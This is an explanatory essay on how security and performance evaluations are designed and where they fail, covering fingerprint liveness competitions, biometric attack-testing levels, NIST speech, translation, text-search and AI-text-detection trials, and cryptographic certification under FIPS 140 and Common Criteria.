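The LivDet competitions, which the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University have organized since 2009, provide better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Competitors receive images of live and fake fingerprints, train their software on them and submit it for testing on new images. In the first three competitions, the fakes were made from essentially the same materials. The organizers suspected that competitors were tuning their software to those materials, so in 2015 they added some to the test that were not in the training set. From 2017 on, every material in the test was new to the software.

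Surprisingly, the error rates fell. Micheletto and colleagues averaged the miss rates of the three best algorithms in each competition and got 21.6 percent in 2013, 6.9 percent in 2015, 5.0 percent in 2017 and 4.8 percent in 2019. Deep learning arrived during this period and probably accounts for much of the improvement. By 2019 the results seemed to show that detectors could cope with new materials.

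In 2021 the average jumped to 27 percent, mainly because that year's training fakes were made of latex and a silicone, with nothing resembling glue, and the two glue-like materials in the test were the hardest to detect. Earlier training sets had contained wood glue. The detectors of 2017 and 2019 may therefore have detected fakes made of new materials mainly because those materials resembled the ones used in training.

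The organizers had also started making some moulds from photographs of the prints people leave on their phone screens, which requires much less cooperation from the victim. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) reports results for both methods on the same scanner with the same two casting materials, so they can be compared fairly directly. All ten algorithms in the main challenge missed more of the fakes made from phone-screen prints than of the others. One algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.18 percent to 59 percent. It came from Dermalog, which made the scanner and had trained the algorithm on extra data.

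LivDet also provides some evidence that the forger's skill affects how hard a fake is to detect. Fakes made of liquid Ecoflex, a silicone rubber, were very easy to detect in 2017 but about as hard to detect as fakes made of other materials in 2019. Micheletto and colleagues attribute this partly to an inexperienced operator who made some of the 2017 fakes. The algorithms had also changed, and in 2017 some of the same people supplied fingerprints for both training and testing, which makes detection easier. Still, two laboratories that both report a result for "liquid Ecoflex" may not have run equally hard tests.

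The 2023 competition went further and gave participants only genuine fingerprints and no fakes, with some of the prints coming from unidentified sensors (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, *LivDet2023*, 2023). This is closer to the position of a company facing an attack that nobody has seen before. But a test material is unfamiliar only the first time it is used. Researchers now develop new detectors on old competition data, as in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which uses the 2019 and 2021 sets. The materials that were new to competitors in 2021 are now part of a static benchmark.

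### What a laboratory's pass is worth

A company that wants to sell liveness detection to a bank usually needs a report from a commercial laboratory. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark, so the laboratories have had to invent their own. One of the best known is iBeta, an American company with accreditation from NIST. It limits each level of attack by the cost of materials and the expertise involved, as iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains:

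- At level 1, the attacks are ones a layman could manage, such as photographs, paper masks and videos on a phone, with up to $30 of materials for each type. The test of liveness detection alone consists of 900 attempts with six types of attack, and the system must stop them all.
- At level 2, the budget rises to $300 for each type, which allows masks of silicone, latex or resin. There are 750 attempts with five types, and up to 1 percent may succeed.

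The vendor Unidata adds in *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* that testers get about 24 hours of hands-on preparation at level 2, and that the system may reject no more than 15 percent of genuine users. In 2025 iBeta introduced level 3, which relaxes the limits on time and money. The laboratory uses custom-made hyper-realistic masks and adjusts the lighting and surroundings to suit the system under attack, according to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. Yoti was the first company to pass, Biometric Update reported in January 2026 in *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*.

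These limits are a sensible way to make an open-ended problem finite. A buyer can understand a claim like "No mask costing under $300 got through in our tests." But the claim is weaker than it may sound, because both levels work out to 150 attempts for each type of attack. If the attempts are independent, a system that accepts 1 percent of attempts with a certain kind of mask has a 22 percent chance of stopping all 150. Prices also fall, so a mask too expensive for level 2 one year may fit the budget a few years later.

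Two products with the same pass may not have faced the same attacks, because iBeta selects the types that seem relevant to each system. Clients can't choose the attacks, which protects the test from the most obvious kind of abuse. Biometric Update reported that iBeta also allows a company that fails to retry twice during the preliminary review and once during the test itself. Retries let companies fix faults, but a buyer who sees only the final pass can't tell how many attempts it took.

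Other certificates set different limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, requires 2,100 attempts, 150 for each of 14 types of attack, including four tailored to the product. Its first level allows up to 15 percent of the attempts of each type to succeed, and its second up to 7 percent. A product could therefore let the same type of fake through 22 times and still reach the first level, whereas a single success would fail it at iBeta's level 1. FIDO's test is not easier overall, however, because it always includes sophisticated attacks and also measures how well the system recognizes genuine users. iBeta, which sells both tests, calls FIDO's the more rigorous.

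Marketing tends to blur these differences. NIST forbids accredited laboratories and their clients to claim that ISO has certified a product. They may say only that the test conformed to the standard. The levels don't come from ISO either. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* says that attributing them to ISO is the most repeated mistake in the industry, and iBeta's own 2022 guide made it, describing two main levels as part of the standard.

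### Attacks that skip the camera

FaceTec also had a more basic objection than its complaint about two-dimensional images. In comments on NIST's plans before the evaluation began, it called the 2017 standard long outdated and said that any test should include deepfake video fed directly into the system, Biometric Update reported. FaceTec was right that levels 1 to 3 do not cover such attacks. It argues in its own literature that a product that passes only those levels is still "wide open" to them, and it offers two further levels, which it devised in 2018.

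Ngan and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They excluded injected video, special hardware and systems that ask users to blink or turn their heads, and said the kind of software they tested was a small part of a much larger field. They argued that archived images allow fair, repeatable tests on a large scale. The kind of software they tested also has real uses, for example when a shop takes a passport photograph with an ordinary camera and sends it to the passport office. NIST tested what it could measure well, but by 2023 some of the most worrying attacks were outside the scope of its tests.

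In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data with other data before the system analyses the face. For example, a program can pose as a webcam and supply a deepfake of the victim. The attacker needs no mask and, once the method works, can repeat it thousands of times. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of a new standard, explains that the 30107 series covers only one of nine points at which someone can attack a biometric system. A system that passes every test with masks and photographs may therefore still be vulnerable at the other eight.

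The European standards body CEN moved first, approving a technical specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), in October 2024 for an initial three years of provisional use. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that the FIDO Alliance had since added its own injection requirements. In June, iBeta began testing products against the European specification, according to another sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The ISO version should follow in 2027. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported in July 2026 that European experts are also discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognize.

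The new tests rely less on error rates. Using a method from computer security, a laboratory gives each attack points for the time, expertise and access it requires, and each level covers attacks up to a set total. One of iBeta's experts put the limits at about 39 points for level 2 and 49 for level 3. Scoring attacks this way suits injection, because a software attack that succeeds once will often succeed every time, so the effort of finding it matters more than its success rate. ISO/IEC's draft likewise bases the pass decision on whether the laboratory finds and exploits a weakness, and on the attack's score.

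Points also help with test drift. Suppose an attack scores 45 points today, which puts it in level 3. If better tools bring it down to 35, it moves into level 2 without anyone rewriting the standard. But a product that passed level 2 before the change won't have been tested against that attack, so the date on a certificate matters as much as the level. The results will also depend more on the testers' skill, since finding a way to replace a phone's camera feed is much harder than presenting a mask 150 times.

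Deepfakes are getting separate standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting* is an early project to make tests of deepfake detection in biometric systems comparable, repeatable and transparent. NIST's main effort is for forensic work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) said it wanted forensic examiners to make consistent assessments and a benchmark of the tools' reliability that would stand up in court. It had planned a working group of forensic specialists for early in the year and a first kit of tools, data and a benchmark system for September. An examiner can spend days on one recording, while a bank checking a new customer's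 face has to decide within seconds, so good results on the forensic benchmark would not show that a tool can protect the bank.

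## Speech, translation and text search: new test data for each round

A laboratory that keeps the same hidden photographs for years risks leaks and overused test data. NIST's evaluations of speech and translation mostly use new data in each round instead. NIST publishes the rules, sends every team the same recordings or documents, and scores the output they send back. According to NIST, a round typically ends with a workshop where only participants discuss promising approaches. Teams can then use the old test data to train for the next round.

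New data make it hard to train on the test. For the 2005 translation evaluation, teams could train only on material from before December 1, 2004, and NIST took the test articles from news published between that day and January 24, 2005. The drawback is that each year's scores come from a different test. Attack testing has the same problem, because old attacks stop working and testers have to replace them.

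### When easier data look like progress

Since 1996 NIST has tested whether software can tell if a particular person is speaking in a recording, usually of a telephone call. The usual summary figure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

Przybocki, Martin and Le report in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* that the best system of 2005 had about half the equal error rate of the best system of 2004. Seven systems did at least as well as the previous year's best. The improvement could have come from better software or easier calls.

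An invented example shows how much the calls can matter. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 2 percent of trials when the speaker uses the same phone as in the training recording, and in 10 percent when the phone is different. In the first year 80 percent of the trials involve a different phone, and in the second year only 40 percent do. The error rates of this unchanged system are

first year: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent

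second year: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 percent

Errors have fallen by 38 percent although nobody has improved anything. Now suppose a new system enters in the second year and scores 4.7 percent. It seems to have cut last year's error rate by 3.7 points, but rerunning the old system on the new data shows where the gain came from:

8.4 − 4.7 = (8.4 − 5.2) + (5.2 − 4.7) = 3.2 points from easier data + 0.5 points from better software

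A couple of teams made this check in 2005 by running their "mothballed" 2004 systems on the new calls. Przybocki and colleagues concluded that the 2005 data might have been slightly easier, but that this explained only a small part of the improvement. The data had probably become harder in 2004. The best results with long training recordings got worse that year, when NIST switched to a new collection of calls in which each speaker used one phone number in training and a different one in the test.

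However, the improvement measured by rerunning an old system depends on the test data, because no data set is equally hard for every system. Suppose the new system in the example makes mistakes in 4.5 percent of same-phone trials and 5 percent of different-phone trials, which gives the 4.7 percent above. On the first year's data, its error rate would be 4.9 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the old system. The improvement is therefore 3.5 points on the first year's data and 0.5 points on the other year's, and both figures are correct.

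NIST's own results show a hint of this. For a telephone challenge that began in 2020, NIST divided the speakers between two hidden sets and tested its baseline system on both. *NIST SRE CTS Superset* (2021) reports equal error rates of 4.37 and 4.74 percent with one scoring method, and 4.62 and 4.67 percent with another. The error rate was 8 percent higher on the second set with the first method but only 1 percent higher with the other, and which method did better depended on the set. The gaps are small enough that chance might explain them.

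A more thorough approach is to test every system on every year's data, which is possible only if the old systems still run. Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*, where they ran five generations of methods on eight data sets. They trained each system only on data available by the year of the test. They found that NIST's data had become harder over time, so simply comparing each year's scores would understate the progress.

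The 2020 challenge also combined the two NIST designs. Teams could submit up to three times a day, compared with once every four months for face recognition. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 4,400 valid submissions from 33 teams by December 2021. With that many attempts, teams could easily tune their systems to a live scoreboard, so NIST based the live scores on about 30 percent of the speakers and updated the scores for the rest only occasionally. The teams had all the recordings but did not know which set a trial belonged to. A valid entry also qualified a team for NIST's regular evaluation, which used new data, according to *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022).

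### A translation test that teams had to delete

In machine translation, NIST compared results across years by keeping part of the test the same. In 2008 it offered teams a "progress" set of Arabic and Chinese texts alongside that year's ordinary test. Teams had to return their translations and then delete every copy of the texts (NIST, 2008). NIST used the same set again in 2009 and 2012, and later published it (NIST, 2013).

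The American company BBN scored 0.419 on the Arabic progress set in 2008, 0.438 in 2009 and 0.495 in 2012, on a scale where 1 is best. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) reports that the same 2012 system scored 0.409 on a newer set of Arabic texts. Comparing that score with the one from 2008 would wrongly suggest that BBN had made no progress in four years.

Even with identical texts, the comparison was imperfect. BBN's 2008 entry combined the output of several systems, whereas its 2012 entry was a single system. NIST had also changed the scoring program's penalty for short translations, so NIST (2009) rescored the 2008 entries with the new version. BBN's overall score for Chinese rose from 0.306 to 0.329 between 2008 and 2012, even though its score on the web texts in that set fell from 0.251 to 0.244.

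The arrangement depended on trust, since NIST could not check whether a team had deleted its copies. After the 2012 round, NIST let participants inspect the texts and the human translations, and announced that the set could not be used as a progress test again.

### BLEU becomes the target

New texts don't help if teams learn to exploit the scoring rule. NIST scored translations mainly with BLEU, an automatic measure from IBM that compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations of the same text. The formula is

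BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in a human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. The measure is cheap, and anyone who runs the same program on the same files gets the same score, so its repeatability is excellent.

Its validity is much weaker. Suppose the human translation is "the committee did not approve the plan". The machine translation "the committee did approve the plan" reverses the meaning, yet all six of its words and four of its five word pairs match the human version. "The panel rejected the proposal" gets the meaning right but matches only two words and no pairs. NIST reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using four human translations of each text to allow for differences in wording.

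Developers targeted BLEU directly by having programs adjust their systems' settings to raise the score on practice texts. A higher score could then mean a better translation or just a closer match to the wording that BLEU rewards. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn pointed out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that the entry human judges liked best in NIST's 2005 Arabic evaluation ranked only sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had edited the machine's output, but Callison-Burch and his colleagues also found that BLEU underrated Systran, a rule-based translation program, compared with statistical systems. BLEU was more reliable for comparing two versions of one system than for comparing different kinds of system.

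Other automatic measures often rank systems differently from BLEU. In 2012 NIST also reported TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into a human translation, and METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms. On one set of Chinese texts, the University of Southern California's system came fifth of twelve by BLEU, second by METEOR and eleventh by TER. NIST warned that no single measure captured every aspect of performance. It also ran a separate contest, *Metrics for Machine Translation Evaluation (MetricsMaTr)*, to find automatic measures that closely matched human assessments.

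The academic competition WMT moved further from BLEU. According to *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025), it began in 2005 with BLEU scores, but its organizers later based the official rankings on human judgments. Human judgments are slower and more expensive to collect, and less repeatable because judges disagree, but the organizers accepted this to get a more valid score.

### Documents that nobody judged

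Text search has a different problem, in which a system can lose points for finding something new. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of workshops that began in 1992, tests how well systems find documents on a given topic. One of its 2005 collections had 1,033,461 news stories and 50 topics, so judging every story against every topic would have taken about 52 million decisions.

TREC uses pooling instead. For that collection, assessors judged only the top 55 documents for each topic from each of 50 runs, a run being one system's ranked results for all the topics. That was at most 2,750 documents per topic, less than 0.3 percent of the collection. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, even though nobody has read them for that topic.

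The rule can penalize newer systems. Suppose a new system returns seven relevant documents, but three of them were never in the pool. It gets credit for only four and ranks below an older system that returned five relevant documents, all in the pool.

Researchers can estimate this bias by removing the relevant documents that only one team found and scoring that team again, as if it had arrived late. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, report average changes between 0.5 and 2.2 percent for four earlier collections. Using different assessors could change the scores by about as much, so researchers considered these collections safe to reuse. For two collections that involved searching across languages, the average changes were 6.3 and 8.0 percent.

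One run in 2005 was affected much more. Sabir Research, a US company, had built its queries from 250 terms that were common in relevant documents from an older collection. The run put 2,750 documents into the pools, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Without them, its score would have fallen by 23 percent, from 0.266 to 0.202. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. Most systems give the highest ranks to documents that contain the words in the topic's title, and a large collection has enough of these to fill the pool and crowd out relevant documents that use other words.

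The check works only if somebody enters an unusual system. If all participants search in similar ways, removing what one team found changes little, and the collection looks fair even when it isn't. A shared library of known attacks would have the same problem, since a product would not be marked down for a weakness that no earlier tester had found.

Sabir's run also shows the value of new data. Its queries scored 0.90 on the old documents used to tune them, but only 0.27 on the new ones, slightly above the median for the 2005 runs.

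Judging a random sample of documents is one way to reduce the bias. Soboroff's *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* describes a 2006 TREC test in which assessors judged both a pool and a random sample that reached further down the results. NIST reported that the sample ranked the systems somewhat differently from the pool. Random sampling works here because the documents form a finite list, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from.

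### Writers against detectors

Nobody chose the calls and news stories in these evaluations to defeat a particular system. In April 2024 NIST began a pilot study, part of its GenAI challenge, in which some teams did try to defeat others. "Generator" teams used AI to write summaries meant to pass as human-written, and "detector" teams tried to identify them. Iyer, Seo and colleagues report in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (2025) that 172 organizations and individuals registered, but only six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part.

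Each generator received a topic and about 25 news articles and had to write a summary of no more than 250 words. NIST mixed these with summaries written by people and gave them to the detectors without the source articles. A detector gave each summary a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning it was more likely to be machine-written. In the first round, NIST made all the machine-written summaries with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second and third rounds added summaries from the generator teams. Between rounds, both sides could see their results and improve their systems.

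The main measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate human summaries as more machine-like than machine ones.

Some generators fooled most detectors, and some detectors caught almost every generator. Results for individual pairs in the third round varied enormously:

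| Generator entry | Detector entry | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 417 | 1.00 |
| 114 | 346 | 0.41 |
| 67 | 417 | 0.40 |
| 189 | 409 | 1.00 |
| 189 | 439 | 0.22 |

Detector 417 was perfect against generator 114 (AUC 1.00) but worse than guessing against generator 67 (0.40). Generator 114 did fool another detector. The scores of both detectors and generators therefore depend on their opponents. If nine-tenths of the machine summaries came from generator 114 and the rest from generator 67, detector 417's average AUC would be 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.94. With the proportions reversed, the same detector would average 0.46.

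The real mixture was also uneven. One team supplied 29 of the 47 outside generator entries listed for the last test, so a detector that did well against that team's entries had a large advantage. Public attack competitions have a similar problem, because a system's score depends on who attacks it.

A very low AUC can also be misleading. Detector 474 scored 0.008 against generator 95, but reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.992. The summaries were easy to tell from human writing, and the detector had learned the wrong rule. Iyer and colleagues separate text that is indistinguishable from human writing, which should give an AUC of about 0.5, from text that misleads detectors, which gives a lower one. A generator that misleads one detector very well may fail badly against the next.

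Iyer and colleagues also conclude that detectors generally improved, because more AUC scores were close to 1 in each successive round. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The number of outside detector teams fell from eleven to eight and then to six, so scores may have risen because weaker teams left, and one team made 92 of the 161 entries in the last round. The test sets changed between rounds but overlapped, so detectors were tested again on some summaries after their teams had seen earlier results.

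Running the first-round detectors on the third-round summaries would have been a better check, but the teams ran the software themselves and NIST had only the scores. NIST included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries in every round. Comparing results on only those summaries, for the same topics and teams, would remove the effect of changing opponents, but it would measure progress only against two models that were already old when the study ended in January 2025.

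## Cryptographic modules and smart cards: scoring the effort an attack takes

In NIST's GenAI pilot, a detector's score depended on which generators it faced. Similarly, how secure an encryption product looks depends on who has attacked it. Cryptographers deal with this in three different ways. Laboratories working for NIST's validation programme mostly check products against a list of requirements instead of attacking them. To choose the cipher AES, NIST invited the world's cryptographers to attack the candidates and then standardized the winner. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, laboratories attack each product and score the effort a successful attack takes.

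### Known answers and listed requirements

A cryptographic module is the chip, circuit board or software in a product that encrypts data and holds the keys. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules that NIST has validated under the FIPS 140 standard. NIST has run the validation programme with Canada's Communications Security Establishment since 1995. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

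The laboratory first tests the algorithms. It feeds keys and messages to the module and compares the output with answers NIST already knows. In one AES test, the module encrypts 100,000 times in a chain, each result feeding into the next, so a mistake anywhere almost certainly makes the final result wrong. The laboratory then checks the whole module against the requirements for one of four levels. At level 2, for example, the casing must show evidence of tampering. At level 3, the module must erase its keys if someone opens a removable cover.

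Two laboratories should get the same results from such tests, and the tests find many problems. In an early survey of 164 modules, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80 and documentation errors in 158. Vendors could correct these before the products reached customers.

But known-answer tests mainly catch accidental errors. A chip can return the right answer every time and still reveal its key through tiny changes in power consumption. The 2001 version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, named this kind of attack and stated that no testable requirements for it were available yet. Vendors could describe their defences, but the defences did not have to pass a test.

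Attackers can also bypass the module. In January 2010 the German security company SySS showed that it could unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password, although the drives had level 2 certificates. The program that checked the password ran on the user's computer and sent every drive the same unlocking message. NIST initially thought the fault lay in this program, not in the module it had certified. That was probably correct, but people who had bought a drive because of its certificate still had data that could be read without the password.

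Validation is also slow. In 2023 and 2024, vendors often waited more than a year for the government's review, and NIST began issuing interim certificates to reduce the backlog. These last two years instead of the usual five. A certificate covers one exact version, so a vendor that repairs a flaw has to apply again, though NIST has a quicker route for security fixes. Until the new certificate arrives, a federal customer has to choose between a certified version with the flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

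### AES: three years of open attack

In September 1997, NIST called for a new encryption algorithm to replace an ageing standard whose keys were by then short enough to guess. It received 21 submissions, accepted 15 as complete, and asked everybody to attack them. The attackers chose their own targets and techniques, with no prescribed test method, and published what they found. Many had designed a rival candidate, which gave them a strong reason to look for weaknesses.

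Some candidates failed quickly. Cryptographers in the audience found a serious weakness in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999 and chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000. It issued the standard in November 2001.

This kind of attack is unusually informative for ciphers because they scramble data in repeated rounds, so attackers who can't break the full cipher can try a version with fewer rounds. When NIST made its decision, the best published attack on Rijndael with its shortest key reached seven of the ten rounds. For Serpent, another finalist, attacks reached nine of 32. Serpent therefore had the larger safety margin, but NIST considered Rijndael's adequate and preferred it largely because it ran fast on many kinds of hardware. Even when no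 one could break the full ciphers, people could compare them by the number of rounds broken, a kind of measure that failed attempts to misuse a chatbot usually don't provide.

The competition standardized a cipher that had survived attack, but not the method of attacking it, and another group of cryptographers following the same rules might have found different weaknesses. This mattered less than it would for most products, because the cipher was public and did not change. Anyone could check a published attack, and the results accumulated for years. In 2011 researchers published an attack on the full cipher that was about four times faster than trying every key, but it still needed around 2¹²⁶ steps.

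### Dual_EC_DRBG: when the standard itself is suspect

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so cryptographic products need a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and used two fixed constants whose origin nobody had explained. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have known a secret relation between them and used it to predict the generator's output. NIST left the method in the standard.

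In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* soon linked the claim to Dual_EC_DRBG. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

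Validation could not have caught the problem, because a module that implemented the method faithfully met the standard. It also did not reliably catch modules that implemented the method incorrectly. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, announced that the Dual_EC_DRBG code in their validated module did not work at all. The code had passed every test, although nobody could have been using it.

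NIST's response was fairly thorough, though it came six years after the warning. Within days of the 2013 reports, it advised people to stop using the method. It also denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard, and it reopened this one for public comment. It dropped the method from the draft revision in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. In July 2014, an outside panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST formally described how it develops cryptographic standards and committed to openness and public review. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires.

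### Points for time, skill and equipment

Common Criteria considers the attacker more directly. A government-approved laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product and tries to exploit them, and a national certification body reviews the work. The vendor chooses in advance how strong an attacker the product should resist, on a scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The highest level is common for the chips in passports and bank cards.

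The current instructions for evaluators, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), score attacks with points, as the tests for injected deepfakes do, and use five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
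| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; custom-made 7; several custom-made kinds 9 |

If the attack succeeds, its total determines which levels the product fails:

| Total | Attacker needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
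| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

Suppose an expert extracts the key from a security token after six weeks of work (7 + 6 points). The expert uses only public information (0), needs brief access to a few tokens (1) and works with specialized laboratory equipment (4). The total is

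7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 18

so the attack defeats AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, but the token could still pass at AVA_VAN.3. If the expert had also needed documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement, the total would be 21, and only AVA_VAN.5 would fail.

A product fails if one attack succeeds with an effort score below the required total, no matter how many other attacks it resisted. Liveness detectors are judged similarly, by the type of fake they detect least reliably.

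The required level also limits the evaluators' search. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), they don't have to test potential weaknesses that only a stronger attacker than the target level assumes could exploit. But this limit can't ensure that they find the attacks that take little effort. Evaluators find some weaknesses by remembering a flaw in a similar product, and Common Criteria describes this part of the search as "not reproducible in approach".

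### The same attack on two scales

Smart cards have their own point table because using an attack bought from someone else is much easier than inventing one. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, therefore scores the discovery of an attack and its later use on another card separately, then adds the two scores. A card needs a total of at least 31 to count as resisting a high-level attacker.

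Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts a secret AES key from a chip:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Using it again |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
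| Total | 17 | 9 |

The sum is 26, so the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5. On the general table, the same attack would get about 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for critical knowledge, 1 for access and 4 for equipment. That is also 26, but the general scale rates 26 as "beyond high", so the chip would not fail any level. The rules are consistent because the smart-card table replaces the general one for these products. Still, a score can't be interpreted without knowing which table it came from. Common Criteria also states that its values "are not mathematically proven".

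Evaluators also use the smart-card scale on products where "it was never intended to be used", because few other accepted methods exist, according to O'Donoghue (2026) in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices. The scale concentrates on physical attacks on a card the attacker holds. For a connected phone, a remote attack that works on millions of devices is more worrying. Such an attack often chains several weaknesses together, and the method hardly accounts for chaining.

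O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic among the things that affect how long an attack takes. They could change a score substantially. If an agent helped a merely proficient attacker finish the token attack above in a week, the total would fall from 18 to 9, and the unchanged token would fail every level.

### Do laboratories give the same score?

Two reasonable evaluators can easily disagree about an attack. Suppose a second laboratory thinks a proficient attacker could have carried out the token attack, and that a month would have been enough. Each judgement takes off 3 points, so the total drops to 12 and the token fails AVA_VAN.3 as well.

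Even the official Common Criteria example contains a doubtful rating. The attacker has to guess a four-digit code with no repeated digits and no simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. At 60 guesses an hour, this would take about 42 hours on average. The published total is 1 point, for the time, but the example also assumes "easy access", which is worth another point in the table. This possible error makes no difference here, because any total below 10 fails every level, but it would matter for a total near a boundary.

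The smart-card community has worked hard to reduce such differences. ENISA classifies equipment mainly by price, as standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000, and custom-made above that. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones, while a proficient attacker follows existing instructions. Certification bodies keep confidential examples of past ratings, and a group of specialists maintains a catalogue of attacks that every laboratory must consider, though it need not carry them all out. The guidance also suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a laboratory that departs from this must explain why. If the laboratory and the vendor can't agree on a rating, the certification body decides.

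These measures determine the official score, but they don't show that two laboratories would have reached it independently. No published study seems to have measured how often laboratories do.

France came close to making such a measurement. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets yearly challenges to check the skills of its licensed laboratories, and in 2019 it gave all ten the same encrypted storage device to attack. *Inter-CESTI* (2020) reports that laboratories specializing in software coped well with hardware attacks, and vice versa. Several attacked the device's start-up program by different methods. However, ANSSI had deliberately given the laboratories different test plans, mostly outside their specialities. The challenge therefore tested competence well, but it couldn't show whether the laboratories agreed.

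Automated tools would make agreement easier, and parts of Common Criteria have moved towards them. Eurosmart's *Added-value of high level security evaluation methodology versus Push-button testing* (2019) accepts that such tools are useful but defends skilled attack testing at the higher levels. Eurosmart represents the smart-card industry, whose members sell highly certified products, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

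Independent evidence supports it, though. ANSSI had published a protected version of AES for researchers to study, and a preliminary check with 100,000 measurements found no sign that it leaked its key. *Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations* describes how researchers who knew the design then recovered the whole key from fewer than 2,000 measurements. Any competent laboratory could repeat the preliminary check and get the same reassuring result.

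### Two flaws that evaluators missed

In October 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in how a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated keys. It affected identity cards, login tokens and computers from several major manufacturers, including about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. According to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that found the flaw, it had been in products with both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012. So both schemes missed it for at least five years. Public accounts don't give a reliable count of the evaluations involved.

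RSA, the company from the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, argued in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) that evaluators check whether a product implements a function securely, not whether the function itself is secure. On this view, Infineon's fast method of generating keys was never evaluated. This fits the rules, since Common Criteria excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. But it is a poor excuse from the customer's point of view, because an attacker can exploit a weakness whether or not the evaluation covered it.

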